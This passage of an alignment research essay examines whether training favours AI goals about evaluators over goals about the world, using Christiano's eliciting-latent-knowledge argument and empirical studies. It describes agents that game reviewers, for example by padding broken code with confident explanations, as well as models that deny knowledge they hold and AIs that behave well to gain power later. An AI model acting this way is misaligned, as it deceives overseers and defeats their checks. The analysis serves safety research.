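P(human simulator) / P(direct translator) = 2^(−(N + 1,000)) / 2^(−(N + 10,000)) = 2^9,000

or about 10^2,709 to 1. The two solutions differ in length by only nine parts in a billion. But the world model cancels, and the prior depends on the absolute difference that remains.

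Nobody has measured any of these numbers, but the argument needs only that the direct translator be more than a few bits longer than the evaluator predictor. The calculation also assumes that both solutions use the same world model. If using a direct translator let the network save 9,000 bits anywhere in the trillion-bit world model, the two solutions would have the same total length.

One reader of the proposal asked how a count of bits could apply to gradient descent, which adjusts continuous parameters. The reply was that a penalty on moving the weights far from their starting point amounts to a bell-curve prior over the weights, so solutions that need larger adjustments are less probable. Experiments on small networks by Mingard and colleagues give this some support. But it is an idealisation to assume that each extra bit keeps halving the probability over thousands of bits, so 2^9,000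 is best read as a very large number that holds only if the premises do.

### Paying for language twice

Christiano attributes the gap to redundant information in the direct translator. The world model includes people who talk, so it already includes how they use words. The direct translator adds a separate account of that usage. The human simulator needs only the first account, because it specifies humans and infers language from them.

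A model that already simulates people can reuse that simulation to predict an evaluator, so there is no good reason for it to use extra capacity on a separate way of translating its representation of the world into answers. But the simulation only produces what the evaluator would believe, which may be false.

The diagnosis suggests using the account of language to shorten the account of humans, and Christiano sketched a model with two answering components to do this. The diagnosis also casts doubt on the figure of 10,000 bits. A direct translator might borrow its vocabulary from the people in the world model, using words as they do but applying them to what is really there. That could be much shorter than a second account of language. Christiano wrote that it was unclear whether such a short version existed, or whether it would also copy the people's mistakes.

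*What Values May an AI Learn?*, a blog post by simonskade, describes a hypothetical case where the gap in complexity nearly disappears. A chatbot has a separate critic that reads the chatbot's internal model and learns to predict the reward a human will give. To favour honesty, the critic has to compare the proposed text with what the model believes. To favour saying what the user thinks is true, it has to compare the text with what the model believes the user believes. The model probably computes both differences already, because both help to predict the user's reply. The circuits for the two comparisons are therefore about equally complex, and simonskade expects the critic to learn the second only because it predicts reward better.

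Christiano's gap is large because his direct translator has to build the link between world model and language from scratch, while simonskade's chatbot already has that link. Both agree that predicting the evaluator is easy. simonskade adds that current language models don't have a separate critic and start out by generalising from human reasoning, which probably contributes a lot to their mostly nice behaviour.

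### How well do language models predict people?

In 2021, the idea that a capable model would be good at simulating people was a conjecture. Researchers have since tested it in several ways. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the larger tests, which the team has since rerun with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys and played economic games for real money, then did both again two weeks later. The researchers then gave the model one participant's interview and survey answers, told it to imitate that person, and asked it General Social Survey questions whose answers they had held back.

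The model matched the person's answer 72.8 percent of the time, close to the 79.5 percent rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. But always giving the sample's most common answer scored 59.3 percent, and a simulation given only the person's demographics scored 60.4 percent. The full simulation covered about two thirds of the 20-point gap between always giving the most common answer and matching people as often as they match themselves.

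In the economic games, it did no better than predicting the sample mean every time. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.29, against 0.28 for the sample mean and 0.21 for the participants' own repeat choices. The simulated players' choices were closer than real players' choices to the one that earned the most money.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got weaker results from a similar method. They gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared its answers with that person's in 19 new preregistered studies with 164 outcomes. The average correlation between people and their simulations was 0.20. Measured by distance on the answer scale, accuracy was 74.8 percent, but a model given no information about the person reached 73.4 percent and random answers reached 62.9 percent. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*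 (2026) reports the same problem with personality questionnaires, where a model can have a low average error while mostly giving the answers people in general would give.

Park and colleagues checked for this problem in their own data. Simulations that knew only a person's demographics agreed with a simulation of nobody in particular 75 percent of the time and with the real person 61 percent of the time. When interviews and surveys were added, agreement with the generic simulation fell to 64 percent and agreement with the real person rose to 73 percent. So a current model can simulate a specific person rather than a generic one, at least on social attitudes, if it has hours of material about that person.

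Further training on human choices also improves a language model's predictions of people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained the open language model Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, was better than specialised cognitive models at predicting the choices of people who were not in its training data, in all but one experiment.

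Llama's performance before this extra training is more relevant to the reuse argument. Its prediction error averaged 0.58, compared with 0.56 for the specialised models, which psychologists had built for particular tasks, and 0.44 for Centaur. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the choice a person made, so lower is better. Training on ordinary text had therefore already made Llama nearly as good at predicting these choices as the specialised models. The extra training left Llama's own weights unchanged and added parameters equal to 0.15 percent of the original number.

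An addition that is small relative to the world model can still be large relative to the gap between two goals. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the small percentage added comes to about 105 million parameters. Even at one bit each, that would be about 100,000 times the 1,000 bits in Christiano's example. The comparison is loose, since the added parameters served 160 different experiments and the network may have needed only a fraction of their capacity.

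*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about treating Centaur's success as a sign that it works the way human minds do. The reuse argument doesn't depend on that dispute, because a model only has to predict people correctly to simulate them.

It does need those predictions to exist somewhere in the network where another component can use them. In *Reading Between the Tokens*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) looked for such predictions by describing voters in six national elections to seven models and reading the models' internal activations instead of their answers. For some parties, countries and kinds of description, the activations predicted votes better than the models' stated answers did. These models therefore contain information about human preferences that a simple readout can pick up, even when their output doesn't make full use of it.

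### Predicting a rater's verdict

Raters in AI training mostly compare two responses and say which is better, and models predict these verdicts less well than they predict survey answers. *PEBS* (2026) describes a seven-billion-parameter model that learned from the preferences of about 1,100 people, then picked the response that 278 other people preferred 64 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell which response suits a particular user, the best frontier model scored below 76 percent in every domain.

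*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of single raters. Its 32 trained annotators made 4,200 judgements, each time reading a pair of chatbot responses and choosing one or declaring themselves neutral. Four language models, all from earlier generations, then predicted each annotator's choices after seeing up to eight of that annotator's past judgements. Adding the annotator's spoken explanations improved the predictions most. Adding records of clicks and reading times often made them worse.

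With no information about the annotator, the models were right 45 percent of the time on harmlessness and 50 percent on helpfulness. The best settings reached 58 and 57 percent. Averaged over all settings, the method did not reliably beat always predicting the annotator's most frequent label.

The hardest cases were the roughly one-fifth of items where an annotator disagreed with the majority. In those cases, the simulations predicted the annotator's label 37 percent of the time on harmlessness and 36 percent on helpfulness. He and colleagues treat this as evidence that the simulations capture something about the individual, since always predicting the majority label would get every such case wrong. Both rates are only slightly better than picking one of the three labels at random.

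Some of the shortfall is unpredictable noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants rejudged the same pairs of responses after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. The sample is small and the task differs from the others, but the result suggests that a score in the sixties may be closer to the highest achievable score than it looks.

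Newer models also do better. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) compared AI judges with human majority votes in a study of interface design. GPT-5.4 reached 67 percent of the ceiling set by agreement among the humans, and GPT-5.5 reached 82 percent. Results from older models, such as those in *PERSONAJUDGE*, are therefore weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

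### The average rater and the unusual one

Models predict a group's verdict much better than an individual's. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a GPT-5 judge's ratings followed the human average more closely than those of 29 of the 36 human raters. The judge's ratings were about as informative as the mean rating of two randomly chosen people. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), Amin, Tian and colleagues argue that this pattern is general and has a statistical cause. A language model's low variance can make it more accurate than a human annotator at estimating a group's opinion, even when the annotator belongs to the group.

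A company that writes a detailed grading guide to make its graders consistent also makes them even easier to predict. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) gave 13 language models and three doctoral students the same instructions for classification tasks from 14 political science studies. Apart from one older and weaker model, the models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another. The models also disagreed among themselves mainly on the texts that divided the students. When the researchers clarified a vague set of instructions, agreement rose both among the students and between the students and the models.

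Unusual raters are harder to predict. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 specialised prediction algorithms on 46 datasets of text ratings and found larger errors for people who disagreed more with other raters. The number of ratings a person had supplied made no detectable difference. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in prompted language models. Many models' predictions of how individual learners would rate feedback correlated with the real ratings at only about 0.1 without examples, and the best reached 0.48 with them.

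This difference matters because a human simulator and a direct translator give different answers only where the evaluators are wrong. If nearly everyone would make a mistake, such as believing a clean camera feed, a model with a good picture of the average person can predict it without learning anything about the particular graders. A mistake specific to one tired reviewer or one company's odd procedure is much harder to predict. So the reuse argument is strongest for errors that people share, which are also the errors another layer of human reviewers is least likely to catch.

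Some quirks of a particular process are easy to learn, however. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) studied a set of human preference labels from Anthropic. Ten models using only the text scored below 0.74 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding a few simple signals, including the response's length, its toxicity and whether it was a refusal, raised the best score to 0.84. Not all of these signals are flaws in the labels, since refusing can be right. But "these graders like longer answers" is a short rule that a network can learn from the labels without modelling the graders' minds.

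Most of the studies also give the model far less to go on than training would. Eight past judgements are far fewer than the thousands of verdicts a model receives from one grading process during training. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a majority vote of eight AI judges with no special training did worse than a single eight-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences for the same kind of task. The smaller model learned something from a process's own verdicts that general knowledge of people had not supplied.

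Storing that knowledge in the network adds back bits that the role encoding seemed to save. Suppose the pointer to the label takes 1,000 bits and a thorough account of one company's graders takes another 3,000 that the world model would not otherwise contain. The human simulator then needs 4,000 bits against the direct translator's 10,000, and the odds in its favor fall from 2^9,000 to 2^6,000. The two need the same number of bits only when the special knowledge reaches 9,000 bits.

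A network doesn't have to store all this either. Under a simplicity prior, a detail about the graders is worth storing only if it reduces error on the training labels by more bits than it takes to describe. Otherwise, the network can predict a typical grader instead. Neither the human simulator nor the direct translator then predicts an unusual grader's mistakes, so poor prediction of individuals reduces the human simulator's lead only slightly. It does limit how precisely a system with an evaluator goal could exploit one particular grader.

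### When the evaluator is not a person

In Christiano's example, people write the labels, but many scores in current training come from software tests or other AI models. *Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which the language model Qwen2.5-32B gives each response 0 to 2 points on several criteria, and the average becomes the reward. A model that is good at simulating humans might be bad at simulating such a judge.

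Centaur offers some evidence that a model can be good at predicting people without being good at predicting a different kind of decision-maker. In one experiment, it predicted either human players or an artificial agent with matched statistics in economic games. It was right about the humans 64 percent of the time and about the agent 35 percent of the time. Binz and colleagues count the failure on the agent in Centaur's favour, because they wanted a model of people and human participants in the original study had shown the same pattern.

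AI judges differ from people as decision-makers, but they are very similar to the models they grade. In *M-GATE* (2026), a test of writing and translation in many languages, three AI judges' scores correlated with each other at about 0.83 and with human raters' scores at about 0.65. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two frontier models from different companies gave the same label in 67 of 90 cases on a difficult astronomy task. Their agreement was 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.17 among the human annotators. Some other pairs of models agreed much less, with scores as low as 0.20.

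A language model can often predict an AI judge's verdict without a theory of the judge, because the verdict it would give itself is already a fair prediction. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) points to another advantage, which is that a single model makes all the judgements, so its preferences should be more consistent than those of human evaluators, who each bring their own.

AI judges also have biases that are large and easy to describe. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), human annotators marked about 20 percent of the facts about a user as relevant to a request, while AI judges marked 40 to 60 percent. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that AI judges of creative writing strongly favoured the output of reasoning models, possibly because of surface features such as sentence length. It also lists biases documented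 in earlier research, including preferences for long answers and for the judge's own output. Each of these biases would take very few bits to store.

If a coding model can see the software tests, it doesn't need to simulate anyone, because it can run the code and read the result. If the tests are hidden, it has to guess what their writer thought to check, which again means predicting the person or model that wrote them. The original premise was that models already simulate people. For these evaluators, the argument needs the broader premise that models can already predict or run whatever produces the score. That seems true of many current AI judges and visible tests, and less true of a secret audit with its own rules.

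### From predicting evaluators to aiming at them

All of this evidence concerns the ability to predict an evaluator, but a model with an evaluator goal also chooses its actions based on those predictions. The difference hardly arises for the question-answerer in Christiano's example, which is a human simulator once a component looks up the predicted label and prints it. An agent that writes software or runs a vault has to choose among actions, and it could accurately predict the evaluator's verdict on each one and still choose for some other reason.

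Agents with goals about the world also need to predict evaluators. A coding agent whose only goal is working software still benefits from anticipating what a reviewer will misunderstand, because it can then explain the code and get the fix accepted. Skill at predicting evaluators is about as likely in a model with goals about the world as in one with goals about evaluators, so finding it is almost no evidence of which goals a model has.

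*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple readout on the internal activations of two open models, one Gemma and one Qwen, to predict which tasks each model would prefer. The readout predicted preferences on new tasks with correlations of 0.87 and 0.94, and it also worked on new topics and other personas the model played. It did better than a readout from a separate text encoder, which suggests that it captured how the model valued a task and not just what the task was about.

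So a character's preference can influence a model's choices while the model plays that character. This gives the reuse argument a possible mechanism, since a model that predicts a grader's preferences might start acting on them. But a model that plays a helpful assistant while predicting a strict grader normally represents the grader's preferences as facts about someone else. Training would have to connect those facts to the model's own choices, and the persona results don't show that it does.

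For the ability to predict an evaluator to lead to a goal about the evaluator, the model must first consult its prediction of the verdict when it chooses what to do. Training could bring this about, because an agent that checks its plans against a predicted verdict will avoid some low scores. The model must also follow the predicted verdict even when it doesn't match the actual outcome. An agent with a goal about the world could consult the same prediction but overrule it when it knew better. Finding out whether trained models follow the verdict requires experiments on their behaviour, because benchmarks of how well they predict people measure only the ability.

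The bit count also has to change. An agent needs machinery to compare the likely results of its actions and pick the best one. It needs this machinery for any goal, so the machinery cancels out of the comparison, as the trillion-bit world model did. That leaves the length of the pointer that specifies which result to optimize, which for an evaluator goal is the verdict.

The research on simulating people gives good reason to think that a large language model needs only a short pointer to ordinary human graders or AI judges. That research doesn't measure how long a pointer a world goal would need. Christiano's figure of 10,000 bits was for translating an entire world model into language, and an agent that wants a diamond to stay in a vault may not have to translate anything if it can reuse its existing concept of a diamond.

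## How cheap is a goal about the world for the same model?

A language model needs few extra bits to predict its evaluators because ordinary training has already given it a model of people. The same training has also taught it what a diamond is and what it means for code to work. An agent with a goal about the world could reuse those concepts, just as an agent with a goal about its evaluators reuses its model of the reviewer. The 10,000 bits that Christiano allowed for translation would then be part of the world model that both agents share, so they would cancel when the two goals are compared. Each goal would need only a short pointer to something the model already represents.

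Training text also favors models that keep the two concepts separate. Programmers often write about software that passed every test and then crashed, and detective stories depend on the difference between what happened and what the witnesses believe. A model with a single concept for "the code works" and "the reviewer approved the code" would predict such text badly.

If this reply is right, the two goals are about equally short, so neither has an advantage. The reply also assumes that the concept a model learns from text is the one it uses to predict what will happen, and most of the disagreement is about that assumption.

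### Why a network would have a concept of a tree

*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) gives the optimistic case. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would predict its trees perfectly, but no variable in it would stand for a tree. To count the trees, someone would first have to specify which arrangements of molecules are trees. Wentworth calls this specification the embedding of the concept, and in the simulation it would be long. In many trained neural networks, the embedding of "tree" is very short. It may be one neuron, or one direction in the activations of a few neurons.

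Wentworth explains this with the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. An abstraction is natural if it summarises all the information about a thing that matters to anything far away, and if it doesn't depend much on what counts as far away. A tree's presence makes a difference to someone across the field, but the exact position of a molecule inside its trunk doesn't, because noise from the air in between drowns it out. A network that has to predict distant events, and can't pass along every molecule's position, does better by passing along the summary. If so, networks with quite different designs should arrive at many of the same concepts, and people should share many of those concepts, because their memories are limited too.

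Wentworth gave a 70 percent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple embedding of human values. He later explained that this estimate was about the things people care about and raised it to at least 85 percent, but he was less sure about values themselves. A diamond in a vault is one of the things people care about, so the higher estimate applies to it.

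A network can have a simple embedding of human values without aiming at them. In Wentworth's story, developers next train the network on data about what people want. The data are a flawed proxy, but so noisy that they fit human values as well as they fit the process that produced them. Using the embedding is then an easy way to score well, and the noise hides any further gain from modelling how people collected the data. This requires labels accurate enough to pick out the right concept but too noisy for modelling their source to improve the score. Wentworth concedes that no such level of noise may exist.

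Wentworth puts the chance of success at 10 to 20 percent if the embedding is simple. Multiplying by the original 70 percent gives 7 to 14 percent, which matches Wentworth's short-term estimate of about 10 percent for the whole route. The long-term estimate is perhaps half that. Wentworth most expects the route to fail because developers keep whichever systems seem to work, which selects for systems that look right.

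The reuse argument narrows the window. A network needs many labels to build a model of its raters from the labels alone, and until then the concept of human values is the better guess. A language model that already represents typical raters may need only a few labels to pick out that representation as a slightly better fit than the concept of human values.

### Translation grows with the AI

Christiano and colleagues compared the complexity of a direct translator and a human simulator in their SmartVault example, and the comparison at first favours the translator. A human simulator needs a complete model of a person, including every concept, how the concepts relate, and a way to draw conclusions from footage. A direct translator needs only a rule for finding each concept in the predictor. A penalty on complexity, such as weight decay or stopping training early, might therefore favour the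 direct translator. Developers could widen the gap by training a reporter to answer a single question, such as which places contain diamonds. The translator would then need rules for only a few concepts, while the simulator would still need the complete model of the person.

The counterexample is a bigger predictor. The human simulator's length depends only on the person, who stays the same as AI systems grow. The translator's length also depends on the predictor. Suppose we ask how many people are in the room. If the predictor represents the world as rigid bodies, the translator's rule is fairly short. If it represents molecules, the rule must also specify which clusters of molecules make up a body. The rule is longer still for atoms, and longest for fields.

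Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model of a person takes 100,000 bits and that each of the four layers adds 30,000 bits to the translator. The translator is then shorter than the model of a person for the predictor that represents atoms (90,000 bits), but longer for the one that represents fields (120,000 bits). Christiano and colleagues grant that the example is unrealistic and that physics could not have endless new layers. They think other kinds of mismatch could have the same effect, and point out that the inner workings of existing networks already look complex enough to make the translator long.

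An *ontology* is the set of things a model uses to represent the world, and an *ontology mismatch* occurs when the AI's set doesn't match ours. The AI might use finer units than people do, as in the example of the room, or broader ones, such as principles of sociology that predict events without referring to any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, where the network's internal structures are neither finer nor broader than human concepts, and people might not recognise them as concepts at all.

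If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, a mismatch as severe as the one in the room will be rare, because a predictor with limited capacity would keep a summary for "person". This argument weakens as capacity grows, because a network with more capacity has less need to summarise. It may also find useful summaries that people lack.

A language model must have human concepts in some form, since it could not predict human text without them. It is therefore more likely than a predictor trained only on video to have already learned how to translate between human concepts and its own model of the world. But suppose developers train a language model further on the vault's sensor data. It might use the ordinary concept of a diamond to predict what people will write, and some representation of atoms and circuits to predict what the camera will show. If a theft works in a way nobody has described,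 only the second representation might register it. Training on text would then have linked the two representations only in the cases people write about, and the model would still have to learn the link for the rest.

### A detour through the camera

Christiano also examined what a network might do where that link is missing. Suppose that a person thinks of the world as solid objects, and the AI thinks of it as small parts that can move separately. The AI has two ways to answer a question in the person's terms:

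AI's state of the world → correspondence c → person's state of the world → answer

AI's state of the world → predicted footage → state a person would infer → answer

The upper route, which is the intended one, uses a map, c, to convert the AI's description of the situation directly into the person's. The lower route uses the AI's world model to generate footage and then works out what a person would conclude from it. Like the two reporters in the vault, the two routes agree whenever the footage is accurate. If somebody has hacked the camera, the lower route loses the AI's knowledge of the hack because it passes through the footage.

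The upper route has to specify c, while the lower route has to specify the person's world model. That model may take few bits to specify, because it has to agree with the AI's own model about ordinary footage. Christiano suspected that the lower route was shorter. People presumably learn their world models by something like a search for simple models that predict well, so such a model would be easy to find under a simplicity prior, but no comparable process keeps c simple.

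This argument applies even if the AI doesn't predict people for any other purpose. The chemical-plant system has no model of people to reuse, but it could still have this problem if it had to explain the plant to its operators.

Christiano called the argument shaky. The AI's world model and c together nearly determine the person's world model, so specifying c may save as many bits as it uses. If the lower route does win, though, it undermines the idea of a short pointer to the world. An agent might pursue "the diamond is safe" using a concept it learned through the footage. It would then have an evaluator goal, even though the concept has the right name and gives the right answer in every ordinary case.

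### Is there a short pointer to the truth?

Researchers began testing parts of this dispute on language models in 2023. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained eight open models on each of 12 sets of questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. In the arithmetic set, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

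The team then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on Alice's easiest questions. For Alice, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so these examples can't show which of the two a probe has learned. The two differ on Bob's hardest questions, where the best kind of probe recovered 75 percent of the gap in performance between untruthful and truthful contexts, compared with 89 percent without the jump in difficulty. Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, but those in later layers sometimes tracked the model's output.

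So a model that has learned to give Bob's wrong answers still represents the right ones in a form that a linear probe can read. Probes trained on Bob's answers also didn't simply follow the output when the name changed to Alice, which suggests that the models had readable directions for both Bob's rule and the truth. A linear probe has one weight per dimension of the layer, whatever it detects, so the two pointers are equally long by that measure, as we would expect if the prepaid-translation reply is right.

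The mistakes in this experiment followed one-line rules, and the models had at most 12 billion parameters. The result was also somewhat fragile, since average recovery across the probing methods fell from 63 to 41 percent when the team varied the wording of the prompts for one model.

Mallen and colleagues found their best pointer with the help of correct labels. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, examined methods that look for the truth without any. The best known, contrast-consistent search, takes each question once with "yes" added (x⁺) and once with "no" added (x⁻), and looks for a probe p that minimises

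[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

summed over all the questions. The left-hand term requires the two probabilities to add up to one, and the right-hand term rules out answering 50 percent to everything. The hope was that few features other than truth would behave this way.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions gets a perfect score. If h is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, divided on any basis, then setting p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes the left-hand term zero. The right-hand term is also zero, because one of the two probabilities is always zero. The truth therefore gets a perfect score, but so do a character's opinion and a random division of the questions. As in the measurement regress, inductive bias determines which one is selected.

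In the experiments, the unsupervised methods often found the wrong feature. The team gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. The methods then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the probes detected the added word instead. When the team added a randomly chosen statement that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, the probes learned Alice's opinion. In another test, the prompt described Alice's position only in general terms, and almost half the contrast-consistent probes learned her opinion on the questions that position covered. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting points.

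The prompts favored Alice by calling her an expert whom everyone copies, and a model trained to follow instructions showed as clear an effect only when the opinion was stated more emphatically. However, the results by Mallen and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their contrast-consistent probes recovered 54 percent of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 percent when the training data included Bob's.

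Later work supports the claim that models contain knowledge their answers don't show. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Another model, acting as an auditor, could often work out the fact. The most effective techniques wrote the opening of the model's reply and let the model complete it. *MechELK* (2026) looks for knowledge in a model's internal features and then tests whether it affects the output. It identified such knowledge in 78.3 percent of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows.

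These studies show that a readable representation of the truth often exists. But they mostly use facts that the researchers could check, so they provide less evidence about the theft that no human could describe. They also don't show which representation a model would adopt as its target if it had only imperfect labels to learn from.

### Which concept do imperfect labels select?

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this by having small models supervise large ones. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They scored the larger model, the student, by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

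(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. A student that copies its supervisor exactly scores 0, and one that ignores all of the supervisor's mistakes could score 1.

Copying the supervisor would have fit the training labels better than answering correctly, because the supervisor produced the labels. Even so, students on the language tasks recovered about 20% of the gap with ordinary training, and about 80% when Burns and colleagues added a loss term that encouraged confident answers even where they contradicted the labels. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them.

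This may not show that large models lean towards the truth, because the supervisors were small networks whose mistakes may have been hard for the students to reproduce. Burns and colleagues therefore tested other kinds of mistakes. In one test, the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, so that the student could imitate it perfectly, and the student did hardly better than the supervisor. When they instead flipped correct labels at random to produce the same error rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

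In the test closest to the reuse argument, the team added a sentence to every question that gave the supervisor's verdict and asked what the student thought. Recovery fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, or from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the extra term for confidence. Copying the supervisor fit the labels better in the original experiment too, so the main change was how easily the student could do it. Burns and colleagues warned that their main results might be too optimistic, because future models would probably be very good at predicting people.

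Students often generalised well at first and then started to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Using correct labels to stop training at the best moment raised recovery on the language tasks by 15 percentage points. When the mistakes followed an easy rule, such as getting the longest questions wrong, students began copying them much sooner.

Research since then has mostly confirmed that the type of mistake matters. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) studied 12 supervisor-student pairs on 15 tasks and attributes the gains to differences in what the two models know. Some of the theory reviewed in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) predicts gains when the student cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (November 2026) argues that a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate supervisor isn't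 always the best one.

Other results show how much the gains depend on training conditions. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that earlier explanations assumed that the student had more capacity than its teacher, was regularised more heavily or differently, or stopped training early. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) warns that too much training makes the student overfit the weak labels. In the mathematical setting of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), a student trained on biased labels does not converge on the right answer however much data it gets. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports nearly lossless transfer, but it does this by removing the labels that a learned filter marks as untrustworthy.

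Human evaluators are close to the worst case here, because a language model can represent the mistakes most people share and is therefore likely to learn them.

A model may also learn a concept other than the truth or the supervisor's opinion. *Generalization Analogies* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) trained reward models, which judge which of two responses follows an instruction better, and tested them on 69 shifts from one kind of data to another. A 30-billion-parameter model trained only on Python problems reached 84 percent accuracy on questions about American history. But a model trained on ordinary instructions preferred plainly disobedient responses when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying, and it favoured answers that repeated common human misconceptions.

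Clymer and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to recognise a character typical of internet text. Across all tests, the trained model was right 66 percent of the time, but it agreed 70 percent of the time with a crude rule that picks the response with the higher probability under the untrained model. Larger models did no better on average on the tests designed to expose such errors, though the largest had only 30 billion parameters. Most of the training examples in these tests had clearly good and bad answers, so label errors probably don't explain the result. The training data fit both "follow the instruction" and "sound like a helpful person on the internet", and the models often learned the second.

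### Could fifty bits decide anything?

If the model already has all the relevant concepts, any remaining difference in length may be tiny. Carlsmith estimated this difference between the goals of AIs that behave well to gain power later and the goals of other AIs, but the same arithmetic applies to any two goals.

If a network with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 percent of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes at most a million parameters on average, or one millionth of the network. The network has these concepts whatever its goal is, so goals differ only in how many extra parameters it takes to use a concept as a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but it is not obviously harder to aim at for someone who has learned both.

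Carlsmith then imagines a model with 2^50 concepts, about a million billion, stored in a kind of numbered list. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept its own number, so an efficient pointer takes no more than 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the network.

Under a strict simplicity prior, a 50-bit difference would still make the shorter goal 2^50 times as probable, however large the network is. Carlsmith doesn't assume that training works this way. In the account Carlsmith finds most compelling, simple algorithms use fewer parameters, which leaves more free to improve performance on the task. Saving 50 parameters out of a trillion would then give the shorter goal almost no advantage.

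The strict version also makes strange predictions. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal that could motivate good behaviour in training, an AI might end up with it even though its training had nothing to do with hydrogen. Carlsmith doubts this. A concept that comes up constantly in training may be easier to turn into a goal, but the intended outcome and the reward both do, so this doesn't clearly favour either goal.

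Nobody has shown that the preference Mingard and colleagues measured in small networks also determines which of two pointers a large language model learns.

A small difference in length is also easy to outweigh. In another of Carlsmith's illustrations, each step of gradient descent provides at least one bit of selection, so 100 extra steps could overcome prior odds of 2^100 to 1. A large training run may include more than a million steps. At one bit per step, about 50 steps could cancel a 50-bit advantage for the world goal, and that advantage would decide the outcome only if the evaluator goal scored no higher.

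## Would a goal about the world survive training that pays for pleasing the evaluator?

The two goals earn different scores when evaluators make mistakes that the model can predict. Suppose a company's reviewers regularly approve broken code if it comes with a long, confident explanation. An agent that aims for approval will write such explanations and outscore one that aims only for working code. Each such mistake is evidence against the world goal, and the evidence accumulates over training.

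### How many mistakes cancel a head start?

Suppose the world goal starts with an advantage of 9,000 bits, which is the gap in Christiano's illustration with the sides reversed. Treat training as learning to predict the reviewers' verdicts. When the reviewers are right, their verdict has a probability of 99 percent under either goal, so it favours neither. When they approve broken code because of its explanation, their verdict still has a probability of 99 percent under the evaluator goal, but only 1 percent under the world goal. The ratio is 99 to 1, or about 6.6 bits. After k such mistakes,

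log₂ [P(W | data) / P(E | data)] = 9,000 − 6.6k

The world goal's advantage runs out after about 1,360 mistakes, or about one in every 735 verdicts in a run of a million. After ten more mistakes, the evaluator goal is 2^66 times as probable as the world goal.

Only predictable mistakes count in this way. If a tired reviewer presses the wrong button, the verdict is equally surprising under both goals, so the odds don't change. Partly predictable mistakes count for less. Suppose reviewers approve a certain kind of broken code half the time, and the evaluator goal predicts this rate. Each wrong approval then favours the evaluator goal by 5.6 bits, and each correct rejection counts against it by about 1 bit. With equal numbers of each, it would take about 1,930 wrong approvals to cancel the 9,000 bits.

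An agent might aim for working code but add a long explanation whenever the code fails. This is the world goal plus one exception. If the exception takes 500 bits to describe, 76 mistakes are enough to offset the added complexity. Training could therefore corrupt the world goal one habit at a time, long before it favored a complete evaluator goal.

### Cleaner labels and shorter training

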